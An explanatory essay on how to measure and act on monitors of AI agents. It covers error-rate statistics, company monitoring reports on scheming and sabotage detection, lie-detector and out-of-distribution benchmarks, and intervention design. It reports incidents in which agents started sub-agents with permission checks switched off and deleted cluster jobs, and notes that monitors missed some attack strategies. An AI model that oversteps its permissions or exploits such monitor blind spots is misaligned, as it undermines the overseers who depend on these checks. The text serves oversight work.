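Engineers can estimate the false alarm rate from ordinary use. When failures are rare, almost every run is healthy, so the share of all runs the monitor flags is close to its false alarm rate. The miss rate is harder to measure because the ten missed failures in the example are hidden among almost 10 million unflagged runs.

Staff find some failures without the monitor's help, so the developer can estimate the monitor's miss rate by checking how many of those failures it also flagged. The estimate is too low if staff and the monitor notice the same blatant cases. Suppose 40 of the 100 failures are blatant, such as a deleted database, and 60 are subtle, such as a quietly weakened test. If staff report 20 of the blatant failures, and the monitor flags every blatant failure but no subtle ones, the estimated miss rate is 0% when the true rate is 60%.

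Engineers can also plant failures so that they don't have to search for them. The bias then depends on how the planted failures differ from real ones. Engineers plant failures they have thought of, and they may have designed the monitor to catch the same ones, so the measured miss rate may be too low. If testers try hard to defeat the monitor, their cases may be harder to detect than anything an agent does by accident, and the measured miss rate may be too high.

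The number of planted failures limits what a test can show. If the monitor catches all of n independent failures, the calculation behind the minimum size of a calibration set also limits its miss rate. With 95% confidence, the miss rate is at most about

−ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n.

If a monitor misses none of n failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 300 failures, the limit is 1%. A single miss raises it to about 4.7/n, or 1.6%.

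The failures used to measure a monitor's miss rate have to be independent and resemble real ones. Ten attacks reworded 30 times each may provide little more evidence than ten independent cases, and catching all ten would only show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 26%.

### Auditing the runs without an alarm

Reviewers can instead check a random sample of unflagged runs. This finds real failures, including those that nobody noticed at the time, but it requires a very large sample when failures are rare.

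If reviewers find no failures in 300 unflagged runs, the rule of three limits the share of failures among unflagged runs to 1%. The miss rate could still be far higher than 1%, because 1% of almost 10 million runs is about 100,000 failures, and the monitor caught only 90. To show that the monitor missed at most 100 failures, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 unflagged runs and find no failures. Even then, the miss rate could be as high as 100/190, or 53%.

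The base-rate problem also applies to reviewers. If they wrongly judge one healthy run in 1,000 to be a failure, an audit of 300,000 runs produces about 300 apparent misses, although the sample probably contains no real ones.

An audit takes less reviewing if reviewers concentrate on runs that nearly set off an alarm. They might check 10% of the runs that scored just below the threshold and 0.01% of the rest. Each failure found in the first group counts as 10 failures, and each one in the second counts as 10,000. If the reviewers judge correctly, the estimated total is right on average, but finding one failure in the second group raises it by 10,000.

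A language model can search far more transcripts than people can. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes such a search for models that had reached the open internet. Another search followed eleven months in which traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback vendors ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biological content. The setting that disabled blocking also disabled the record of what the classifiers flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check the transcripts, and that the model flagged 1,197 as high risk.

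According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), only 62 of the flagged transcripts did not come from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62. This is reassuring about the flagged transcripts, but the model that flagged them may have missed others.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

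In March 2026, OpenAI published figures on the monitor that checks its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them because of red-teaming. No real conversation set off an alert at the highest level, which is meant for failures such as coherent scheming.

Even if there were only 10 million runs and each counted as one conversation, the monitor raised moderate alerts on about 0.01% of them, so the false alarm rate for moderate alerts can hardly have been higher than that.

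These results provide much less evidence about misses. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and it also found incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, but this comparison can't show how many failures both the monitor and employees missed. Similarly, the absence of top-level alerts could mean either that no agent schemed or that the monitor failed to recognise scheming.

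Anthropic published more detailed measurements in April 2026, in a report on the risks from its model Claude Mythos Preview. Its two main monitors work offline, which means that they check what an agent did only afterwards. Both use Claude Opus 4.6. One reads only the agent's output, including its reasoning, while the other also reads the prompts. The results depend heavily on the test:

| Test | Monitor | Share flagged |
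|---|---|---|
| Models trained to misbehave | Output only | 3 of 3 |
| Invented reasoning about harmful high-stakes actions | Output only | 72% |
| Invented transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | Prompts and output | 100% |
| Agents attempting a secret side task in the SHADE-Arena test | Prompts and output | 94–97% |
| Internal transcripts selected for recklessness or security risk | Prompts and output | 5 of 7 |
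| MonitorBench Hard, a set of 20 difficult cases run three times each | Prompts and output | 87% |
| The same cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | Prompts and output | 63% |
| The most effective attack strategy devised by a human tester | Prompts and output | About 0% |
| All monitored internal traffic | Output only | 1.2% |
| All monitored internal traffic | Prompts and output | 1% |

No single detection rate summarises this table. Anthropic's best guess is that its monitors detect most kinds of misaligned behaviour by a coding agent at a high rate, except deliberate underperformance. The tests with the highest rates mostly use artificial cases, and there are only seven internal transcripts, which are probably closest to everyday failures.

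An earlier version of the second monitor gave its verdict without reasoning first. It flagged 92% of the invented transcripts and 0.3% of internal traffic, compared with 100% and 1% for the later version. Part of the difference in flagged traffic may come from changes in the traffic itself, since Anthropic measured the two versions at different times. The earlier version detected six of the seven internal transcripts, slightly more than the later version.

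If a monitor flags 1% of traffic, its flags need further filtering. If one transcript in 100,000 contained a serious failure and the monitor caught 90% of these failures, only about one flag in 1,100 would be real.

### From a flag to a human reviewer

Anthropic's second stage removes 95% of the flags raised by the first stage, a monitor that reads prompts and output. A program then summarises the remaining flags and passes about 30 summaries a week to a researcher. The first stage can therefore flag a failure that no person ever sees.

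In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, criticises both companies' figures for this reason. It objects that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks reach human review. It also argues that OpenAI's perfect score on staff reports means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge how well either company's monitoring works as a whole.

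For the whole pipeline, the detection rate is a product:

share of failures monitored × share of those flagged × share of those passed to a reviewer × share of those the reviewer escalates.

If the third of the pipeline's four steps succeeds 80% of the time and the others succeed 90% of the time, the pipeline catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 58%, of failures. A developer that reported only the monitor's 90% would make the pipeline seem much more reliable than it is.

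GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor for each type of use, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. Outsiders could then multiply these shares to estimate the overall share of attacks that are escalated. GovAI also asks companies to make the synthetic attacks realistic, since otherwise the estimates would not apply to real attacks.

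In a small test described in its April report, Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal red-teaming exercise into a day of traffic, and the second stage passed four of them on to a researcher. This partly answers GovAI's objection, but with only five transcripts and one miss, the true miss rate could be as high as 66% at 95% confidence. Anthropic did not run this test on the output-only monitor, and it regularly changes the filters without measuring how many more failures they discard.

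Two real incidents show that the second stage matters. In both, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both exchanges, but the pipeline did not bring them to a researcher's attention. Anthropic suspects that the second stage focused too much on behaviour linked to its most serious risk scenarios.

Anthropic argues that a high miss rate on single attacks would matter less because a misaligned model would probably attack more than once. If a monitor independently missed 40% of attacks, it would miss all five in a series of five about 1% of the time. This calculation doesn't hold if a model repeats a strategy that the monitor can't recognise, such as the one that escaped detection almost every time. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to reliably find and use such strategies.

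### Coverage and delay

Coverage, the first factor in the product, varies widely within Anthropic. According to ai.rud.is, the prompt-and-output monitor checks 25% of the important tool calls made through common coding-agent software, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and 0.02% of the remaining internal traffic.

Sampling 25% of calls covers more than 25% of tasks. If a task has ten such calls and the software samples each one independently, the chance of picking at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, a task with 100 calls has only an 18% chance of having at least one sampled. According to the blog post, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all took place in traffic sampled at this lower rate.

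Another incident was not monitored at all. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

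Later in August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that offline monitoring now covers most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents.

GovAI also wants companies to publish the time between an attack and its detection. A case of unauthorised access by people shows why this should be measured separately from response time. In April 2026, contractors obtained a key to several Anthropic models and could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Almost all of the exposure came before the company knew, so a faster response would barely have reduced it.

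### How much monitors differ

The developers' figures come from different agents, test cases and definitions of failure, so they can't show which model makes the better monitor. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on the same 3,010 cases. Half of the cases contain misbehaviour, and each of these is paired with a harmless case for the same request. The misbehaviour is of three kinds: violations of safety rules or permissions, answers distorted by a user's opinion or another misleading cue, and specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole instead of doing the task as intended.

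Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). In Yang and colleagues' linear fit, a miss rate of 10% corresponds to a false alarm rate of about 45%. But the fit explains less than a third of the variation, and some models did better than others on both measures. Yang and colleagues mostly tested models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, so stronger models may do better.

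Detection also depended on the type of misbehaviour. Violations of safety rules were the easiest to detect. Telling the monitor to quote evidence made them easier still, but led to many more false alarms. Monitors often missed distorted answers, where the influence may be spread over the whole text, with no single passage to quote.

None of these results shows that a monitor is suitable for rare failures. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% has a precision of 90% on a test set in which half the cases are failures, but only about 0.009% if one run in 100,000 fails. A benchmark of this size is also too small to confirm the false alarm rate of nine in a million needed in the earlier example. Even if a model flagged none of the 1,505 harmless cases, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.2%, more than 200 times that rate.

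### Failures unlike those in training

A measured miss rate applies only to the kinds of failure in the test. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, as a monitor. Training on insecure code cut its miss rate on the insecure code in the test from 59% to zero, but raised its miss rate on specification gaming in programming tasks from 49% to 86%. After training on all the available data, which included no specification gaming, the monitor still missed 70% of the specification gaming.

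Lie detectors have a similar problem. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Anthropic, August 2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings. In many of these settings, a model first answered a neutral question and then came under pressure to answer differently, for instance from instructions to represent a family with a scandal to hide. If the model contradicted its first answer, GPT-5 reviewed the contradiction as a possible lie.

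Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to detect lies, using half the types of lie for training and the other half for testing. On the types used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the untrained model whether there was a lie. More training did not close the gap between the two groups.

This gap is larger than it looks for a monitor with a strict limit on false alarms. If the scores of lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 would detect 50% of lies at a false alarm rate of 1%, while one with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75 would detect roughly 6% to 9%.

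The detectors seem to have learned to recognize particular situations rather than what lies have in common. Training on models that falsely denied being able to handle one kind of task helped detect models that deliberately played bad chess, where the lie is also about ability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Problems with the labels may be part of the reason, since GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them on review, and a model playing a character may not be lying in the ordinary sense.

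Not every monitor fails on new types of lie. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without special training, just by answering questions about whether there was a lie. However, Hopkins and colleagues tested controlled situations, not deception by agents at work.

It is hard to test commercial safety classifiers on new failures, because their training data may already include them. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own classifiers on data from which they had excluded seven types of failure. They set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The classifier based on Gemma 2 9B then caught 90.8% of familiar failures, but an average of only 31.3% across the new types:

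| New type of failure | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training | 46.3% |
| Scheming | 37.1% |
| Secretly using tools | 2.8% |
| Lying about tools that failed or don't exist | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% |

Feng and colleagues tried to improve detection by adding two measures of how unusual a conversation is. The first is how improbable its words are under a model trained on safe conversations. The second is how far the classifier's internal activations lie from those for safe training examples. Adding both raised average detection of new failures to 39.2% without lowering it for familiar ones. With both, a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier did about as well as one 20 times larger without them. However, the Gemma classifier still caught fewer than 3% of the cases in each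 of the last three rows of the table.

The extra measures caused many false alarms on unusual conversations, which are often harmless. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, a language the classifier had not been trained on. The classifier alone flagged none of them, but with both measures it flagged 97.8%. The 1% limit on false alarms had been set using familiar conversations and did not hold for the Swahili ones.

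The activation measure caused most of these false alarms and was easy to correct. When only that measure was added to the classifier, including 20 Swahili examples in its reference data cut the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, while the average detection rate across new and familiar failures stayed at 44.8%. A developer can make the same correction for any unusual traffic once reviewers have seen enough of it to know that it is harmless.

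## Designing the response to an alarm that may be false

A company that knows its monitor's error rates still has to decide how to respond to an alarm. Stepping in may save a failing task, but it may also ruin one that was going well. Whether a monitor does more good than harm therefore depends on the response as well as on how well the monitor detects failures.

### The net effect of intervening

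As before, b is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. Two more numbers describe the response. R is the share of detected failures that it rescues, and S is the share of falsely flagged successes that it spoils. Intervening changes the success rate by

bDR − (1 − b)FS.

Suppose 20% of tasks fail, the monitor detects 80% of failures and has a false alarm rate of 20%, and the response rescues 30% of the failures it reaches but spoils 40% of the healthy tasks it interrupts. For 1,000 tasks, this gives:

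| | Tasks that would have failed | Tasks that would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 800 |
| Alarms | 160 | 160 |
| Outcomes changed by the response | 48 rescued | 64 spoiled |

The success rate falls from 80% to 78.4%. Catching all 200 failures would still leave a loss, because it would rescue only 60 tasks. The company would break even if it cut the false alarm rate to 15% or found a gentler response that spoiled only 30% of the healthy tasks flagged by mistake.

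In terms of precision, intervening raises the success rate only if

precision > S / (R + S).

Here that is 0.4 / 0.7, or 57%, and the monitor's precision is 50%. In the company's usual example, 40 of the 59 alarms each day are real, so the same response would rescue 12 tasks a day and spoil about 8. If only one task in 1,000 failed, the response would still spoil about 8 tasks a day but rescue about one every four days.

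This calculation treats a rescued task and a spoiled one as equally important. If letting a failure through is ten times as bad as spoiling a healthy task, each rescue counts ten times and the required precision drops to 0.4 / 3.4, or 12%. So with the same error rates, a monitor can be worth acting on when it guards a production database but not when it checks trivia answers.

### Accurate critics that lowered success

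In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a good failure predictor interrupts AI agents. They trained a small language model, the critic, to estimate at each step how likely an agent was to fail. On tasks it had not trained on, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94. When its estimate exceeded 60%, the software either undid the agent's latest action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning that failure was likely. Agents could take at most 15 actions and receive at most three interventions.

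Vasudev and colleagues tried both responses, with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, on three agents and three sets of tasks. The tasks came from HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts; GAIA, which tests general assistants; and ALFWorld, which simulates household chores.

| Tasks | Agent | Success without the critic | Success with the critic, across the four settings |
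|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

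The critic never raised the success rate on HotpotQA or GAIA, and it cut MiniMax's by at least 25 points on both. It helped only on ALFWorld, by at most 2.8 points. Agents nearly always fail on ALFWorld, so there were few successes that the critic could turn into failures.

Better prediction would not have helped much. On HotpotQA with Qwen, the success rate was 57% without intervention, 51% when the critic chose when to interrupt, and 49% when interruptions were equally frequent but random. No threshold between 40% and 90% reached 57%. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that undoing actions with perfect prediction, meaning only in runs that would otherwise fail, would raise success on HotpotQA by 4 to 8 points.

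Nearly all the harm came from interventions in an agent's first two steps. Often the agent already had the right answer, but when the software undid its action, the agent dropped that answer and started an unnecessary search, which triggered further interventions. Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening that early. They also suggest running the agent to completion twice and picking the better result. If the better result were always picked, this would raise success on HotpotQA by 7 to 11 points. This works for answering questions, but not for agents that change live data, because the effects of both attempts would remain.

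They also recommend a pilot in which the company runs 50 to 100 tasks both with and without the monitor. The share of failures that turn into successes estimates DR, and the share of successes that turn into failures estimates FS. In a pilot on ALFWorld, 89% of tasks failed without the monitor. With it, 12% of these failures turned into successes, and 56% of the successes turned into failures. The formula gives a gain of about 5 percentage points (0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56), and the full test found a smaller gain.

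A small pilot can suggest that intervening helps when it actually hurts, or the reverse. At a success rate of 11%, a pilot of 50 tasks has only five or six successes from which to estimate how often intervening causes a failure. Agents also behave differently from run to run, so some tasks would change outcome without any intervention. These changes inflate both the share of failures that intervening appears to fix and the share of successes it appears to break, but they cancel out on average in the net effect. Vasudev and colleagues tested only whether a pilot predicts results on the same kind of task, and they expect pilots to transfer poorly to other kinds.

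An agent's risk of failure also only partly indicates whether it needs help. Two agents may each have a 70% chance of failing, one because it overlooked a file that a hint would reveal, the other because the task is impossible. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' runs up to a given point, then tried different responses. On ALFWorld, they trained two otherwise identical predictors, one on whether the agent would fail and the other on how much intervening would help. The average loss from not choosing the best available response was 0.51 with the first predictor and 0.09 with the second. The improvement was small on two reasoning benchmarks, where intervening made less difference.

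### Alarms that come too late to help

Whether a response can still rescue a task also depends on when the alarm comes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied this with simulated robot arms. They saved the complete state of the robot and its control model every 8 or 10 steps, then restarted several times from each saved state. In some restarts the robot continued as it was. In others it first ran a scripted recovery, in which it froze, lowered and opened the gripper if it was closed, and moved the arm back. The whole study used 128,340 restarts.

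The rescue window closes at the last saved state from which at least one available response has an estimated success chance of 50% or more. In the main test of one control model, 66 runs failed. Of these, 14 had a rescue window when the robot could only continue, and 34 had one when it could also use the scripted recovery. For those 34, the median window closed at step 64 of 220. Better responses can therefore make the same monitor more useful.

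The recovery script did not always help. With a deliberately weakened control model, 41 of 87 failures were recoverable using the script, compared with 51 when the robot was allowed to continue. The chance of rescue can also fall and later rise again, so the window for rescue may have gaps.

One of the monitors in the study counts how long the robot's hand has stayed almost still. In the same main test, it detected 88% of failures but raised its alarms at step 133 on average, when most rescue windows had closed. The only benefit left was to stop a doomed attempt before its time limit at step 220 and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms this benefit could pay for. They measured costs in resets and assumed that a typical successful run costs a tenth of a reset. The highest false alarm rate at which stopping still pays is

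b / (1 − b) × D × (time saved per detected failure) / (cost of a false alarm).

Here 13.7% of runs failed (b), and the monitor flagged 87.9% of those (D). An alarm on a failing run saved 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets. A false alarm added the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, counting the reset itself and a fresh attempt, minus the time the interrupted run would still have taken. These figures put the limit on the false alarm rate at 1.0%, but the monitor's rate was 7.25%. If a monitor recognised every failure at the first step, the limit would still be only 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the control model and on when the false alarms came.

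Another monitor, which reads the control model's internal activations, ranked failures well but had a much higher false alarm rate than intended. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set its threshold to give a 5% rate on validation data, but the rate on held-out tasks averaged 26.5% over three repetitions. Acting on those alarms required about half a reset more per completed task than never intervening.

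These results cover only failures in which the robot ran out of time, so stopping early could save only the remaining time. Stopping would be worth far more if failures broke equipment. The results also depend on assumed prices, although the monitor that looks for a motionless hand still produced a net loss when a successful run was worth half as much as a reset. The activation monitor did reduce costs slightly when the control model was weakened and failed in 34% of runs.

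Robotics researchers usually judge monitors by detection and timing. For example, *REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) lists stopping, replanning, switching to a fallback and calling a person as responses that an early warning allows, but its main scores cover only correct alarms, false alarms and how early alarms come. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied five measures of this kind to 15 combinations of monitor and test data, 61 of the 75 verdicts were favourable. But judged by the losses from stopping and resetting, none of the 15 combinations was clearly better than never intervening.

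### Different thresholds for different responses

If one response needs higher precision than another, the company can give each its own threshold. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes two such thresholds for monitoring SWE-agent, an agent that fixes software bugs. The method reduces the agent's record to a sequence of action types, such as "search" and "edit", and builds a map of which types follow which. A monitor replays each new run on this map and raises an alarm when the agent cycles through the same types too much.

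| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 86.4% |
| Failures caught | 11.3% | 85.2% |
| Average point in the run at which the alarm comes | 59% | 39% |
| Response Cho and colleagues suggest | Reset the agent automatically | Alert a person |

An automatic reset destroys the agent's progress without anyone checking the alarm first, so false alarms have to be rare. If a person reviews alarms first, they can dismiss the false ones, so a company can tolerate more of them in exchange for catching more failures.

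SWE-agent failed in 84.3% of these runs, so flagging every run would already give a precision of 84.3%, which makes the monitor's figures less impressive. At the loose threshold, the monitor flagged about 83% of all runs, including roughly seven in ten of the successful ones, so a person who answered every alert would save little work compared with checking every run.

The 100% precision probably rests on about 38 alarms, since Cho and colleagues kept about 400 runs for testing and 337 of those would have been failures. The other 63 or so runs succeeded without a false alarm, but that could still happen with a false alarm rate of almost 5%. At that rate, precision could fall to about 11% on an agent that failed in only 5% of its tasks. Resets may also achieve little, since 38 of them would rescue about six tasks if fresh attempts succeeded as often as the average run.

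### From logging to stopping

A company usually has more than two responses to choose from. They differ in what a false alarm costs and whether anyone can undo the damage. For the table below, suppose that every response except logging saves 100 minutes of an engineer's time when the alarm is real. If a false alarm costs c minutes, the response pays off when precision exceeds c / (c + 100). (The costs are illustrative.)

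| Response | Undoing it after a false alarm | Cost of a false alarm | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | Nothing to undo | Almost nothing | Almost none |
| Run a second check while the agent works | Nothing to undo | 0.1 minutes | 0.1% |
| Pause the agent | Resume it | 5 minutes | 5% |
| Pause it and ask a person | Resume it, though the person has lost time | 10 minutes | 9% |
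| Roll back its recent changes | Reapply them from a saved copy, unless other work now depends on the old version | 50 minutes | 33% |
| Stop it for good | Start a new agent, which lacks the old one's working memory | 300 minutes | 75% |

The company's alarms have a precision of 68%, which is high enough to justify rolling back an agent's changes but not stopping the agent permanently. If only one task in 1,000 failed, precision would be about 4%, and an alarm would justify only a second check.

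The company can move down the table as evidence accumulates. Suppose a second check keeps 80% of the real alarms and removes 95% of the false ones. The 59 daily alarms then fall to about 33, of which 32 are real. That 97% precision is high enough to justify stopping an agent for good. The second check also dismisses eight real failures, so the company can keep a milder response in place, such as refusing any further deletions until the task ends.

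The best moment for a reversible response is just before an irreversible action, because an agent can do a lot of damage while a second check runs. For example, if an agent is about to send customer data to an outside address, which can't be undone, the company should pause the agent first and then check whether the alarm was false. If it was, the company can lift the pause.

The order in the table does not always hold. Pausing an agent halfway through moving a database may leave half the records in the old format and half in the new one, and other programs may then fail. A company that wants to pause agents has to design their tasks with safe stopping points. A response that leaves files untouched can also do harm. The warnings that Vasudev and colleagues added changed only the text the agent read, yet MiniMax did slightly worse on HotpotQA with them than when the software undid its actions.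 Companies should measure how many healthy tasks each response spoils instead of guessing from how mild it looks.

### What stopping an agent settles

If a server is suspected of having stopped, shutting it down makes the suspicion true. But if a company stops an agent suspected of stealing passwords, whether the agent stole them is as uncertain as before. The company can then take any step that depends only on the agent being stopped. For example, another agent can take over its files without the two overwriting each other's work, provided that the company has also revoked the first agent's credentials and stopped any programs or further agents it started. Deleting the agent's work, changing every password or reporting the user who gave it the task requires evidence about what the agent did.

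Replacing an AI agent after an alarm also helps less than replacing a server after a crash. If the old server crashed because its power supply failed, for example, the new one does not inherit that fault. But a new agent that runs on the same model, with the same instructions, may well repeat the old one's mistake when it reads the same misleading web page.

Stopping an agent can destroy the evidence reviewers need to tell whether the alarm was real, unless someone first saves the agent's records and a copy of its files. If that evidence is lost and a company counts every stopped task as a failure, it would calculate a precision of 100% for its monitor, however many healthy tasks it had stopped.

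### Switching to a fallback

The company can hand control to a simpler system instead of stopping the original one. The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s for control software in machines such as aircraft. A small switching program decides whether a complex or a simple controller is in charge. The complex controller performs better, but nobody can prove that it is safe. Engineers can prove that the simple one keeps the machine safe if it starts in any of a known set of states.

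The switching program checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe if it took over, so it does not have to judge whether the complex controller has failed. If the simple controller could, the complex one may keep running, even if it is badly faulty. When the machine could soon leave the set of recoverable states, the simple controller takes over, even if the complex controller's action was justified. An unnecessary switch reduces performance but not safety, much as a wrong suspicion only delays an indulgent algorithm.

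The switch has to come early enough to allow for delay. Suppose a delivery robot is driving towards a wall at speed v. It can accelerate by at most a and brake by c, and up to τ seconds can pass between a dangerous command and the start of braking. In the worst case, the robot accelerates for all of that time, so the simple controller must take over while the distance to the wall is still at least

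vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)² / (2c).

At 2 metres per second, with a = 1 and c = 2 metres per second squared and a delay of half a second, this comes to about 2.7 metres. Without any delay, 1 metre would be enough. The calculation must use the longest possible delay, since a monitor that is fast on average but sometimes slow would let the robot hit the wall. An eventually perfect detector has no maximum delay, and CUSUM's delay of about 18 calls is only an average.

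The same arithmetic applies to deleted data that can be restored. Suppose an agent can delete at most 100 customer records a minute, the company can restore the last 1,000 deletions, and switching the agent to read-only access takes at most six minutes. The agent can delete another 600 records in that time, so the switch has to begin by the 400th deletion. The company can then guarantee that it can restore every deleted record, even without knowing why the agent is deleting them, as long as software outside the agent enforces the limit of 100 a minute. A leaked password can't be made secret again, so the company has to check any action that could leak one before the agent takes it.

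Switching back to the complex controller needs stricter conditions than switching away from it. If the robot switched back as soon as it was 2.7 metres from the wall, it might alternate between the two controllers several times a minute. The designers could require it to stay at least 4 metres from the wall for at least ten seconds first. They should also require a reason to expect the complex controller to behave better, such as a restart or a repaired sensor, and have the system alert an engineer after, for example, the third switch in an hour. Without a repair, the switching rule still protects the robot, but it may never reach its destination.

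All of this depends on the fallback being safe in the situation where it takes over. Read-only access is a safe fallback for an agent that is tidying old records, but perhaps not for one that has just disabled a firewall and was about to turn it back on. Stopping is usually safe for a delivery robot, but not on a level crossing. The fallback should also not share the weaknesses of the system it replaces. If both rely on the same faulty distance sensor, the proof that the simple fallback controller is safe no longer applies.

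### How errors change the people who respond

When the response to an alarm is to ask a person, the monitor's errors affect how well that person works. Psychologists distinguish compliance, acting when the monitor raises an alarm, from reliance, carrying on with other work when it does not. One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and misses only reliance.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; published in *Human Factors* in 2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley studied 32 students who each used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group worked without an alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. Two other groups had alarms that were right in only 60% of trials. One group's alarm caught all 40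 failures but also went off in 32 of the 40 healthy trials. The other group's alarm never went off falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

Dixon and colleagues scored how well each group told failures from healthy trials with d′, a measure on which higher is better and 0 is guessing:

| Group | d′ |
|---|---|
| Alarm always right | 3.20 |
| No alarm | 3.03 |
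| Alarm with many misses | 2.61 |
| Alarm with many false alarms | 2.04 |

The students with many false alarms did worse than those with no alarm. They were right to be sceptical, but still reported a failure in 35% of the false-alarm trials. They also did worse at the joystick task than the group with the perfect alarm, even in trials where their alarm stayed silent. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge when the alarm was silent, but they apparently kept checking it. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

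The experiment had only about eight students per group, and its alarms were far worse than most companies would accept. The difference between the two unreliable alarms on the joystick task could have been due to chance. Research on drivers is mixed as well. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* reports an experiment in which participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings, and cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false alarm rates.

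If false alarms make reviewers less careful, they can end up stopping fewer failures with a more sensitive monitor. With the company's threshold at 0.8, reviewers receive 40 real alarms and 19 false ones a day. If they act correctly on 90% of the real ones, they stop 36 failures. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 gives them 46 real alarms and 95 false ones. If they then act correctly on only 70% of the real ones, they stop about 32. The 90% and 70% figures are illustrative. The company can measure its own percentages by planting failures in the reviewers' queue, and it should do so at the volume of alarms they normally face.

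### When many requests for help arrive at once

People can also fail to respond because they are busy with other alarms. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals across the city. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo's self-driving taxis froze and caused traffic jams.

Waymo's taxis were designed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also sent requests for a person to confirm that going ahead was safe. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. A backlog formed, and slow replies sometimes added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over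 and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

Waymo's account does not give the number of requests or how long the cars waited, but a hypothetical example shows how quickly a queue can grow. Suppose 20 people can each answer one request a minute, and 10 requests a minute arrive on a normal day. During an outage, 50 arrive every minute. After an hour, 1,800 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 90 minutes for an answer. Even if the power then returns and requests fall back to 10 a minute, clearing the queue takes another three hours.

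The average number of alarms is a poor guide to how many people a company needs to handle them. Staffing for the average works only if alarms are largely independent, and a shared cause can set off all of them together. For example, if a company's 500 agents all depend on one service and that service starts returning errors, all 500 could trigger alarms at once.

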